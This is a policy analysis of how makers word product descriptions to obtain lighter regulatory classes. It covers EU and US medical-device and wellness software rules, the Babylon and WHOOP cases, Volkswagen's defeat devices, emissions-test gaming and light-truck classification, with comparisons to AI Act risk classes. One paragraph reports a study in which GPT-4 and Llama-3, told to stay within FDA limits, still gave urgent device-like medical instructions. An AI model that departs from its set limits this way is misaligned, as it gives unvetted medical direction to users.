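The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines intended purpose much as the AI Act does, but also includes what the maker says on the label and in the clinical evaluation, its own assessment of the evidence that the device is safe and works. Software is a medical device if its intended purpose is medical, such as diagnosing or monitoring a disease, but not if it concerns lifestyle and well-being. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a consultancy's guide to the official guidance, whether software qualifies depends "almost entirely" on what the maker claims it does, not on how it works.

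Devices fall into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers of most class I devices declare compliance themselves. For the higher classes, an independent assessor called a notified body must take part before the device goes on sale, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules*.

Rule 11 of the regulation sets the class of software:

- Software that provides information used for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa. It moves to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.
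- Software that monitors physiological processes is also in IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger.
- All other medical software is in class I.

A manufacturer gains little by replacing "diagnosis" with "monitoring", because software for either purpose starts in class IIa. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the national authorities, also applies the monitoring rule only to software intended solely for monitoring, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations*. The law firm Gleiss Lutz observes that Rule 11 leaves virtually no medical software in class I.

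A maker therefore gains most by changing "medical" to "wellness" in its wording. If it denies a medical purpose, it has no duties under device law and avoids the notified-body review it would otherwise usually need. It may also avoid the AI Act's product route to the high-risk class, which depends on that review.

### How the United States infers intended use

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, can consider more than the maker's documents when determining a device's intended use. Under its rules, intended use depends on the "objective intent" of those responsible for the labelling. Their statements, the product's design and the way they distribute it can all show that intent.

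Congress has excluded some software from the definition of a device, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA also leaves low-risk wellness products alone, whether or not they are legally devices. It revised this policy on 6 January 2026 in *General Wellness* (2026), which is not binding. The FDA now accepts wearable products that estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose for wellness purposes, if they do not pierce the skin and meet several other conditions.

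Some of those conditions concern wording. A product loses its wellness status if its labelling, advertising, interface or functions refer to a diagnostic threshold, describe it as "medical grade" or recommend specific treatment. A maker may mention a disease only in limited ways, for instance by saying that exercise "may help to reduce the risk of" high blood pressure. The FDA's list expressly includes the interface, unlike the AI Act's definition of intended purpose, so a product still loses its wellness status if its maker keeps such a claim out of the manual but shows it on the screen.

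### One heart-rate alert with three descriptions

Suppose a wristband measures its wearer's pulse and sends an alert when the resting rate stays above 100 beats per minute. Doctors commonly use that threshold for tachycardia, an abnormally fast heart rate. The maker could describe the same alert in three ways.

| Description | Message to the wearer | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellness | "Your resting heart rate was high over the past few days." | Probably not a device | Wellness product, which the FDA leaves alone |
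| Information | "Your resting rate was above 100. Your doctor can use this reading to find the cause." | Class IIa | Outside the wellness policy, so probably a device |
| Diagnosis | "Tachycardia detected." | Class IIa or higher | Device, probably class II of three |

At an FDA town hall on the new policy, an official, Aneesh Deoras, gave the wellness message as an example of an acceptable alert. Deoras explained that a wellness product may send alerts at a clinical threshold as long as it does not state the number, name the condition, or use colours or sounds that present the reading as abnormal. The maker may also add that wearers should check with their doctor if the result is unexpected. In the EU, that extra sentence would make it harder to deny a medical purpose.

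The FDA's distinction has some basis in safety, because wearers who read "tachycardia" may be more likely to treat themselves than those who read that their heart rate was high. But when the software fails to alert a wearer whose heart rate is dangerous, all three versions give the same false reassurance.

Rewording achieves much less if the app analyses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA describes two programs that analyse five successive intervals between heartbeats, recorded by a portable heart monitor. One diagnoses atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, and the other identifies "a possible heart rhythm irregularity" and recommends further tests. The FDA classes both as devices, partly because they analyse a pattern in a signal. An inspector can check what data a program analyses far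 more easily than what its maker intended.

### When fuller documentation earns a lighter class

Those heart-rhythm examples come from the FDA's guidance on another exclusion, which covers software that helps health professionals make decisions. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
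3. It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment without replacing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Disclosure helps a program meet the fourth criterion. The FDA compares two programs that rank treatments using a database of clinical studies. The program for cancer drugs is not a device because it gives doctors the full studies and shows which ones best match the patient. The program for depression does neither, so it is a device. Under the AI Act's draft guidelines, by contrast, a provider can benefit from describing its system incompletely.

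Disclosure does not guarantee that doctors will read the studies. The FDA says that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, gets worse when people have to act quickly, so it does not grant the exclusion to software for urgent decisions. A program that predicts long-term heart risk from ordinary records can avoid device regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours cannot.

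In January 2026 the FDA relaxed the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA will no longer enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This spares makers from listing pointless alternatives. But the maker is the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate, so the change also creates room for strategic drafting.

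Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued this guidance and the wellness policy without seeking public comment, which they consider unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner presented both as ways to cut unnecessary regulation.

The exclusion does not cover advice to patients. A public symptom checker that suggests what may be wrong is therefore a device under the FDA's reading, even if it shows all its sources. However, the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk software.

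### How far the maker's word binds

Two judgments by the EU's Court of Justice show how far a manufacturer's stated purpose determines whether a product is a medical device. Both concern the older medical devices directive, but the current regulation still requires a medical purpose.

In *Brain Products* (2012), a German company tried to stop its competitor BioSemi from selling a system that records electrical activity in the brain. BioSemi had not certified the system as a medical device and said it was not for medical use. The Court held that a product for investigating how the body works is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. BioSemi's system could therefore stay outside device law even though a hospital might be able to use it for diagnosis.

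*Snitem* (2017) concerned software that compares a patient's data with a prescription and warns of dangerous doses and drug interactions. The EU Court of Justice held that this function makes the software a medical device, even though it does not act in or on the body. If a program has several modules, only those with a medical purpose are devices, and a module that merely stores or transmits data does not qualify. A maker can therefore keep an appointment calendar outside device law, but bundling it with a dose checker does not exempt the dose checker.

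The two judgments are compatible because researchers have non-medical reasons to record brain activity, whereas it is hard to think of a non-medical reason to check a patient's prescription. The maker's statement can decide between several plausible uses of a function, but a statement that the function is non-medical is not credible if its only use is medical.

Neither judgment settles what happens when a company's disclaimer conflicts with its sales material. In *Snitem*, the companies wanted the software to count as a medical device, because that would help them avoid a separate French certification. The Court therefore had no reason to consider a maker that tries to hide a medical purpose.

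National courts can also correct the risk class of a product whose maker accepts that it is a device. In 2024 the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg ruled that a dermatology app sold as class I belonged in class IIa or higher. A competitor had brought the case, as in *Brain Products*. Competitors have a commercial reason to read each other's purpose statements, and they often know the products well enough to dispute those statements.

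### Babylon's symptom checker

Babylon, a British health company, offered a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms and suggested possible causes and what to do next. It registered the chatbot in class I, so no outside body had to review it before release. Babylon told users that the chatbot gave information, not a diagnosis. But in 2018 it publicised a test in which its AI scored 81% on questions modelled on an exam for family doctors, compared with an average of 72% for human candidates.

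David Watkins, a hospital consultant, spent several years testing Babylon's chatbot and publishing answers he considered unsafe. In one comparison, the chatbot mentioned a possible heart attack to a man with chest pain but suggested a panic attack to a woman with the same symptoms. Babylon replied in 2020 that Watkins had run about 2,400 tests and raised fewer than 100 concerns, and that its own doctors had found real errors in only 20. Because Watkins was looking for problems, these figures don't give a failure rate for ordinary users, but the 20 confirmed errors show why an outside review before release might have been useful.

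TechCrunch reported in 2021 that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British device regulator, had written to Watkins to say it shared his concerns. The report also described a gap in the law for chatbots of this kind. Britain still used rules based on the old EU directive, which put most stand-alone software in class I unless it allowed "direct diagnosis" or met another specific test.

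Babylon's case is therefore weak evidence of misclassification. The company had a reason to prefer "information" to "diagnosis", but class I may have been legally correct, and no published document shows that it chose the word to avoid a review. Under Rule 11, calling the output "information" would not have kept the product in class I, because software that provides information used for diagnostic decisions is at least class IIa. The EU closed the gap by changing the test, without having to prove manufacturers' motives.

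### WHOOP's blood-pressure feature

The clearest recent dispute in the United States concerned WHOOP, which sells fitness bands. Its Blood Pressure Insights feature estimates blood pressure each morning, after the wearer has calibrated it once with an ordinary cuff. WHOOP considered it a wellness feature and sold it without FDA clearance, although the company had obtained clearance for its ECG feature.

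The FDA disagreed in a warning letter of 14 July 2025, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025). It argued that a blood-pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the maker says about it. The FDA also cited the promise of "medical-grade" insights on WHOOP's website and the feature's green, yellow and orange gauge, which showed users a target range. It found WHOOP's disclaimers insufficient and cited evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

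The FDA also denied that the feature was low-risk. If the feature gave someone with high blood pressure a normal reading, that person might delay treatment and later have a stroke or heart attack.

Some lawyers thought the FDA had gone too far. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) calls its approach aggressive and notes that the US health secretary had only weeks earlier urged all Americans to use wearables. WHOOP kept selling the feature and told Bloomberg Law in August that it would not disable it (*Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning*, 2025).

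Five months later, the FDA's new wellness policy included an example that closely resembles WHOOP's product. In the example, a wristband may report blood pressure alongside sleep and pulse if the maker has validated the values and makes no medical claims. On 17 June 2026 the FDA closed the case in a second letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026). The FDA wrote that it did not intend to enforce device rules for the feature "as modified", citing both the updated policy and WHOOP's changes to the product and its labelling.

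WHOOP's chief executive, Will Ahmed, presented this as a vindication. According to SGB Online's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, Ahmed said many experts had advised the company to remove the feature, but it had "believed in the strength of science". WHOOP also said that it had trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions and checked the results against clinical readings, and that the FDA had never questioned its accuracy.

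The FDA's promise covers only the modified version of WHOOP's feature, and the agency did not declare that the feature had never been a device. It did not publish a list of the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether WHOOP mainly altered the words, the gauge or the software, or whether those changes would have been enough under the old policy. The FDA may not have questioned the feature's accuracy, but it had never received an application with evidence to assess.

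WHOOP's conduct is also a poor example of strategic drafting. The company changed its description of the product and received lighter regulatory treatment, but it also changed the product and argued its position openly in meetings with the FDA. The case is better evidence that a regulator can move the boundary. In July 2025 the FDA treated estimating blood pressure as a risky function that no disclaimer could make safe, but by January 2026 it was willing to accept it in a product with validated values and the right claims.

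### What studies of claims can measure

These cases became known because a critic, a competitor or a regulator took an interest in one product. Studies that compare many products are more useful for estimating how common the problem is, but they have to start from information the makers have published.

In *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Enabled Software in and as Medical Devices* (2023), Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs compared the marketing of 119 cleared devices with the FDA's public summaries. For 15 of them, the marketing claimed AI capabilities that did not appear in the summary. This shows that companies sometimes describe a product differently to customers and to the regulator, but not that the 15 devices were in the wrong class, since a device can use AI without needing a higher class.

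The sample also excludes the most relevant products, because a maker that calls its app a wellness product has no clearance summary to compare with its marketing. To measure misclassification among wellness apps, researchers would have to collect apps from the app stores, use them and judge which ones have a medical purpose. Their result would depend heavily on their criteria, and the FDA changed its own in 2026.

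In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like decision support* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested how models behave rather than how they are marketed. They gave two general-purpose models, GPT-4 and Llama-3, the FDA's criteria for decision support that is not a device and told them to stay within those limits. The models did so when asked about preventive care, but when asked about emergencies they often gave the kind of specific, urgent instructions that the FDA regulates as a device function.

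Both models are now old, so we can infer little from the results about how often current chatbots do this. But the experiment shows why an instruction or a disclaimer is poor evidence of what a general-purpose system does, and that a regulator can check the system's behavior at low cost by writing a set of medical scenarios and comparing the answers with the legal criteria.

Deciding what follows from a bad result is harder. Under *Brain Products*, the ability to give medical advice does not make a chatbot a medical device in the EU if its developer intends no medical purpose. The FDA has more freedom to infer a purpose from design, but a developer can reply that it designed the chatbot to answer all kinds of questions. That reply is less convincing if the developer advertises the chatbot's medical knowledge or adds a feature for reading test results.

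### How regulators respond to careful wording

The Medical Device Coordination Group revised its guidance on software in June 2025. NSF's *MDCG 2019-11 Rev. 1* (2025) reports that the new version stresses a clear and unambiguous intended purpose. As with AI systems, a precise statement of purpose is easier to test, but a manufacturer can still describe only the harmless part of a product.

Regulators also read marketing together with labelling. The EU definition of intended purpose includes sales material, and the regulation separately forbids makers to suggest uses outside the stated purpose. The FDA expects every claim about a wellness product to stay within its stated use. These checks are easy when the claims are public, as WHOOP's "medical-grade" slogan was. But a maker that learns from that case will leave such phrases out, and the FDA would then have to rely on the product's design.

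Regulators can reclassify devices by changing the rules, as the EU did when Rule 11 moved most medical software out of class I. The EU may now partly reverse this. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of device law after an evaluation found unnecessary costs and delays in patients' access to devices, according to Amand-Eeckhout (2026) of the European Parliament's research service. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) predicts that some software would move to a lower class and no longer need a notified body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* is more sceptical and describes the changes to Rule 11 as modest, with almost all medical software staying in class IIa or above.

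The reform is not yet law. In June 2026 the member states still had work to do before they could agree on a position, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*. The Parliament's health committee has since backed most of the proposal, as RAPS reports in *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is expected to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

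Allowing simple medical apps into class I could give their makers less reason to call them wellness products, which would at least keep the apps under device law. But nobody outside the companies would review the apps before sale, as happened with Babylon.

### The makers' defence of narrow claims

Makers can reasonably argue that narrow wording is honest rather than evasive, because device law requires them to support their claims with evidence. On this view, a company that has tested its heart-rate alert only on healthy adults is being honest when it writes "for fitness use". It should not claim that the alert detects disease. That claim might put the product in a stricter class, but it would also mislead patients.

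Makers can argue that they disclaim a medical purpose because they have not validated the product for it. This argument is convincing when the product does only what they claim. BioSemi, for example, could sell a research instrument to researchers without proving that it diagnosed anything. The argument is less convincing when the product gives users a result that the maker says it has not validated. If an app tells wearers that their heart rhythm looks abnormal, a lack of clinical evidence is a reason to remove the message or run a study rather than to label it "wellness".

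The FDA's new policy partly addresses this problem. A wellness product may not show values that mimic clinical ones unless its maker has validated them, so a company can no longer use its modest claims to justify having no evidence. But Deoras said at the town hall that the policy has no specific validation requirements. The maker may run the tests itself and does not have to publish them, although the FDA can ask for a summary.

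## Evidence from vehicle emissions testing

Car regulators can check a manufacturer's description against exhaust measurements, which don't depend on what the manufacturer wrote. Regulators of wellness apps have no comparable check. People often use "cheating" for several practices that differ in law and in how an inspector would find them. Volkswagen hid software from regulators, while many manufacturers lawfully exploited loose test conditions. In the United States, manufacturers also designed and described family cars so that they counted as trucks, which face easier fuel standards. This last practice is closest to strategic drafting because the manufacturer is choosing a category.

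### The software Volkswagen left out of its applications

A company needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a car model in the United States. Its application must list and justify every auxiliary emission control device, meaning any part of the design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emission controls in response. These devices are often legitimate, but one that weakens the controls in normal driving is an illegal "defeat device" unless an exception applies.

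Volkswagen did not disclose one of its devices. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the device was software in certain Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them.

Researchers outside government found the first evidence. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on the road. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that the team used portable equipment on varied routes in California and drove one car nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways. Two of the cars were also tested at the laboratory of the state's air regulator.

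*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) presents the results. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the US standard allowed, and another emitted 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Both had met the standard in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally met it on the road too, which showed that a diesel could comply outside a laboratory.

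Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them. That explanation became harder to believe because emissions were high both in older cars and in newer ones with a different treatment system, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. In September 2015, after the EPA and the Californian regulator demanded an explanation, the company admitted using defeat devices, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. On 18 September the EPA issued a formal notice of violation. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reports that the EPA found emissions of up to 40 times the standard and that about 482,000 cars in the United States were affected.

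Volkswagen gave a false account of its product rather than a slanted one. Its intent is also unusually clear, because the company pleaded guilty in 2017 to US criminal charges including conspiracy and obstruction of justice.

Volkswagen's cars would have passed a check under the standard conditions, so running a product does not always expose a false account of it. The EPA responded within a week, telling all makers that it would add evaluations designed to look for defeat devices, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). Similarly, an inspector who tests a hiring tool should use applications and settings that the provider did not choose.

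### Lawful use of loose test conditions

The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of each maker's new cars, and calculates the average from laboratory tests. Until 2017 it relied on an undemanding test with generous tolerances. Without making a false statement, makers could fully charge the battery beforehand, run the test at the warm end of the permitted temperature range and declare a result slightly below the measured one.

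*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), an ICCT report, compares official emissions figures with fuel records that German drivers enter on the website Spritmonitor. Real-world emissions exceeded the official figure by 4% for cars registered in 2001 and by about 37% for those registered in 2016. According to an earlier report in the series, of the same title (ICCT, 2024), the official emissions of new cars with combustion engines fell by 19.5% between 2009 and 2022, while their real-world emissions fell by only 5.8%.

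Some gap between laboratory and on-road fuel consumption is inevitable, because no single test matches everyone's driving. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, the economists Reynaert and Sallee (2021) attribute the gap's growth to carmakers "gaming" the test in response to EU policy. According to their Cato Institute summary of the same title, the gap averaged more than 50% for 2014 models, and about 65% of the fuel-economy gains measured in laboratories since the policy began were false. They value the missing emission cuts at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014. Their estimate of the gap is larger than the ICCT's, probably in part because they used Dutch fuel-card records, which mainly cover company cars, while Spritmonitor's users mostly drive private ones.

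The economists' most surprising finding is that buyers gained from the gaming. In their model, gaming saves the maker money, and part of the saving reaches buyers as lower prices. Over a wide range of assumptions, the lower prices outweigh the harm from misleading information, even for buyers who believe the official figures. By 2017, the average owner was spending around €400 a year more on fuel than the brochure figures implied, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017). The finding can still hold because a car that achieved those figures would have cost more to build.

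This result depends on how much of the saving carmakers pass on, and it concerns only buyers. Everyone else still bears the climate damage the policy was meant to reduce. Similarly, an employer might pay less for a misclassified hiring tool while applicants bear the risk, so customer satisfaction would be poor evidence that the lower risk classification did no harm.

Carmakers sometimes want a high emissions figure. The EU set its post-2020 targets as percentage cuts from results under a new test, so higher initial results would make the targets easier to meet. The campaign group Transport & Environment estimated in *Ending the cheating and collusion* that inflating those results by 10 grams per kilometre would eliminate more than half of the regulation's fuel savings up to 2025. An inspector therefore needs to know what a document will be used for to guess which way its author might slant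 it.

### Family cars that counted as trucks

US Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) rules set separate standards for cars and light trucks. The truck standards are easier, originally to avoid penalising work vehicles. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 523.5 Light truck* (2007), a vehicle could qualify as a light truck in several ways, such as having an open cargo bed, being designed for off-road driving, or having seats that the owner could remove with simple tools to leave a flat floor extending to the back.

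Chrysler used the flat-floor rule for its PT Cruiser, a small car. CBS News reports that Chrysler built it on the platform of the Dodge Neon, an ordinary car, and that a flattened rear floor and removable seats were enough for regulators to accept it as a truck. Chrysler was open about its reason. Its spokesman Jan Zverina said "The primary advantage is CAFE" in a 2002 *Automotive News* story quoted by The Autopian.

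The advantage came from averaging. Suppose a maker sells 800,000 large trucks that travel 20 miles per gallon (mpg) and 200,000 small wagons that travel 25 mpg. At the time, the standard was 20.7 mpg for light trucks and 27.5 mpg for cars. CAFE divides the number of vehicles by the total fuel they use per mile, so if the wagons count as trucks, the truck average is:

1,000,000 ÷ (800,000/20 + 200,000/25) = 20.8 mpg

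Counting the wagons as trucks lets the maker's truck fleet meet its fuel economy standard, which it would have missed at 20 mpg without them. The wagons would also have lowered the maker's car average if they had counted as cars. Daniel Becker of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, told CBS News that each PT Cruiser let the company sell another "giant gas guzzler", and called the practice a way to "legally cheat".

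The PT Cruiser does not fully meet the definition of strategic drafting, because Chrysler changed the seats as well as the category, and owners could actually remove them. The case is more like that of an AI provider adding a minor feature to meet an exemption condition, such as a button that recruiters must press to confirm each rejection, although the Commission's draft guidelines would not accept that alone. Light-truck status depended on a physical feature, which inspectors could easily check but makers could also add cheaply.

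The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs the CAFE programme, did not accept every claim. In one letter, it told an enquirer that a proposed vehicle would not qualify under the removable-seat rule. NHTSA later tightened the definition of a truck so that the PT Cruiser would no longer have counted as one, according to WardsAuto's *CAFE Changes Stir Debate*. The U.S. Department of Energy listed models likely to move from truck to car for the 2011 model year, which made up about 6% of 2008 sales.

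The shift towards trucks continued anyway. In its proposed *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), NHTSA reports that light trucks grew from 19.3% of the market in 1975 to 64.7%. The agency says most vehicles in the category cannot realistically drive off-road and are of little use for moving cargo, but have extra features "solely to meet regulatory definitions".

Those figures do not measure gaming, because many buyers like tall vehicles and NHTSA accepts that several factors contributed. The agency was also proposing to weaken the fuel standards, so it had a reason to present the existing rules as distorting the market. Its method of checking classifications is still useful. Makers' reports usually contained only enough data to support the truck classification, so NHTSA compared them with owner's manuals, marketing brochures and specification sheets to find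 every criterion each model met.

NHTSA proposed to require light trucks to have real off-road ability, or a capacity for heavy loads and towing, from the 2028 model year. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, asked for changes and more time in its *Comments on NHTSA SAFE III NPRM* (2026). NHTSA signed the final rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), on 25 September, and it changes how vehicles are classified. Cuccio (2026) writes in *Your Truck Could Be Considered A 'Car' Thanks To This Federal Rule* that the rule effectively redefines the light truck. Carmakers may now have less reason to care about the category, since civil penalties for missing the fuel standards have fallen to zero.

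### "Engine protection" as a reason to switch off the controls

In Europe, the dispute after 2015 was largely about how carmakers justified devices that weakened emission controls. EU law bans defeat devices unless the need for one is "justified in terms of protecting the engine against damage or accident" and for safe operation of the vehicle.

Many diesel cars reduced exhaust gas recirculation in cool weather. Recirculation feeds some exhaust back into the engine, which lowers nitrogen oxide emissions but can leave deposits that clog valves. Makers described the reduction as engine protection. The deposits are a real problem, so the description could be accurate. It could also justify a cheaper design that controlled emissions fully at laboratory temperatures but not during much of a European year.

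The EU's Court of Justice rejected most of this argument. In *CLCV*, decided in December 2020, it held that the exception covers only immediate risks of sudden damage that would make the car dangerous to drive, not gradual wear or clogging.

In July 2022 the Court ruled in three cases on the software update with which Volkswagen had replaced its test-detecting program. With the update, exhaust gas recirculation worked fully only between 15 and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. The German authority had approved the update, but the Court held that the update also contained a defeat device. A maker can rely on the exception for engine protection only if no other technical solution was available when the authority approved the car. Even then, the exception cannot cover a device that would have to operate for most of the year in normal driving, because the exception would then apply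 more often than the ban.

Later rulings let more parties enforce these limits. In November 2022 the Court held that environmental associations must be able to challenge the approval of cars with defeat devices. In March 2023 it held that individual buyers must be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer. In August 2025 it held that a manufacturer cannot escape liability just because an authority had approved the device.

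After these rulings, an authority can compare the device's temperature range with weather records and check which alternatives other makers were using, without having to decide whether the maker sincerely believed in "engine protection". A court that took the same approach to the AI Act's Article 6(3) exemption would give more weight to how often recruiters departed from a tool's suggestions than to whether its maker called it "preparatory" in the manual. The Court might not take this approach, because the two exceptions are worded differently, but it has been reluctant to accept exceptions that apply most of the time.

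### New files, road tests and market checks

Since 2016, carmakers seeking approval in the EU have had to submit an extended documentation package. It describes each auxiliary emission strategy, the conditions in which it operates and why the car needs it. The main text can be up to 100 pages long, plus any necessary annexes. The approval authority keeps the package confidential and must now retain it for at least ten years.

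This requirement resembles the American duty that Volkswagen had ignored, so the package alone would not stop a maker willing to lie. It helps more with slanted descriptions. A maker that claims engine protection has to state specific temperatures and reasons, which an authority can later compare with the car's behaviour. If a strategy is missing from the package, the authority doesn't have to argue about what a vague phrase meant.

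The EU was already preparing road tests before the Volkswagen scandal. Most of the organisations that supplied European data for a study by ICCT (2014) belonged to the group working on those tests. The study covered 15 diesel cars, 97 trips and about 6,400 km. New car models have had to pass an on-road test since September 2017, and all new cars since September 2019. The EU at first allowed cars on the road to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and later reduced this margin.

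The road tests appear to have worked. In independent road measurements, diesel cars approved under the new rules emitted much less nitrogen oxide than earlier models. The evidence is less clear for driving outside the temperatures, speeds and altitudes that the official test covers, where manufacturers have less to gain from keeping emissions low.

Since September 2020, national authorities have also had to check a minimum number of vehicles already on the market. Each country must carry out one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the previous year, and at least five in total. In countries that carry out more than five, at least a fifth of the minimum must be emissions tests. A country with two million new registrations must therefore carry out at least 50 tests, including at least 10 for emissions.

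The effect of these checks is hard to judge. Ten emissions tests cannot cover every model on sale, and authorities choose vehicles partly based on risk and complaints, so the failure rate does not show how common violations are. The minimum does ensure that every country does some checks. The AI Act sets no such minimum for its market surveillance authorities.

### What fuel meters in cars have shown

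The EU began replacing its old laboratory test for CO2 in 2017, and since 2021 it has required new cars with combustion engines, including plug-in hybrids, to have meters that record the total fuel used and distance driven. According to the European Environment Agency's *Real world emissions for cars and vans*, manufacturers collect the readings wirelessly or when a car is in for repair, and national authorities collect them at periodic inspections.

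Díaz and colleagues analysed readings from about 8 million cars and calculated by how much real-world CO2 emissions exceeded the official figures.

| Year of registration | Combustion cars, including ordinary hybrids | Plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

For combustion cars, the new test narrowed the gap between official and real-world figures. Among Spritmonitor users, the gap fell from a peak of about 37% to 11–12% for cars registered between 2021 and 2023. The meters show a larger gap, probably in part because they also cover company cars. Both sources indicate that the gap has started to grow again.

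Plug-in hybrids, which have both a combustion engine and a battery that drivers can charge from the mains, emitted about five times their official figure in 2023. The main reason is an assumption about how people use them. The official figure is a weighted average of emissions with a charged battery and emissions once the battery has run down, and the weight is the share of driving that regulators expect to be electric. Suppose a car emits nothing in electric mode and 150 grams per kilometre with the engine running. If the formula assumes that 80% of driving is electric, the official figure is:

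0.2 × 150 = 30 grams per kilometre

If owners drive electrically only 30% of the time, the real figure is:

0.7 × 150 = 105 grams per kilometre

That is 3.5 times the official figure, although every laboratory measurement was accurate. The European Commission found about the same multiple in an earlier sample, according to Auto Express.

The EU adjusted the formula in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027, but a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2026). Peter Mock, who heads ICCT in Europe, says even the 2025 version does not estimate road emissions accurately. No one can yet confirm this from the meter readings, because they cover only cars registered before the change.

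The meter data also depends partly on the manufacturers. Díaz and colleagues note that none of the readings collected by national authorities had been published, so all the data they used came through manufacturers. They also had to discard about 18% of the records, which were incomplete or failed other basic checks. ICCT's *Avoiding a gap between certified and real-world CO2 emissions*, a study of trucks, found that the vehicles' own data underestimated fuel consumption by about 3.5% and that only the manufacturers could see how the vehicles processed the signals. An error of that size could hide a small change in the gap for combustion cars, but not a fivefold difference for plug-in hybrids. TNO (2025), a Dutch research institute, reports that fuel-card data can be verified against the meters, which provides an outside check.

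Carmakers so far face no direct penalty for a wide gap between official and real emissions, because their CO2 targets still rely only on official figures. The Commission has until the end of 2026 to assess a mechanism that would adjust each maker's results from 2030. The official average for new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 15%. Nearly all of the real reduction came from sales of battery-electric cars, as real emissions from other cars fell by only 1%.

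### Where the comparison with AI fails

The law limits how much of a gas a car may emit per kilometre, and engineers with good instruments can drive the same route and get similar results. No instrument can measure whether a hiring tool "materially influences" a decision, because that depends on what recruiters do with the tool's output. The tool's risk class also depends on its intended purpose.

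Plug-in hybrids are therefore a better guide to AI classification than Volkswagen's diesels. Their official fuel figure depends on an assumption about how drivers use them, much as an exemption for medical summaries depends on officials reading the full reports. Data from the fuel meters showed that the assumption about drivers was wrong. Usage records could test whether officials read the reports, although they would be harder to interpret than fuel data.

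Car authorities see a manufacturer's file before the first sale, whereas an AI provider's exemption assessment may never reach an official. Volkswagen had to deceive officials who were already examining its cars, so the number of scandals in the car industry is a poor guide to how many to expect in AI.

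## What misclassification costs a provider and how inspection changes it

An AI provider that cared only about money would weigh the cost of complying with the stricter class against the chance that an authority would find the misclassification and what the provider would then lose. A short calculation shows that the AI Act's fines could deter a large company even if inspections were rare, but would do little to deter a very small one.

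### The break-even chance

The simplest model of this decision has three quantities:

- C is the compliance cost the provider saves by choosing the lighter class.
- p is the chance that an authority detects the misclassification and punishes it.
- L is the provider's loss if that happens.

Misclassification pays, on average, when C is greater than p × L. The break-even chance is therefore:

p = C ÷ L

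If the real chance is below this figure, the provider expects to save money by misclassifying its system.

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the European Commission estimates the extra cost of compliance at €23,850 to €40,400 per system. According to Mills, this range applies to systems already under product safety and quality management rules, and other systems cost more because their makers have no existing controls to build on. The provider of a CV-ranking tool is probably in the more expensive group, so €40,400 may understate what it saves by avoiding high-risk classification. The range is also a forecast, since the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

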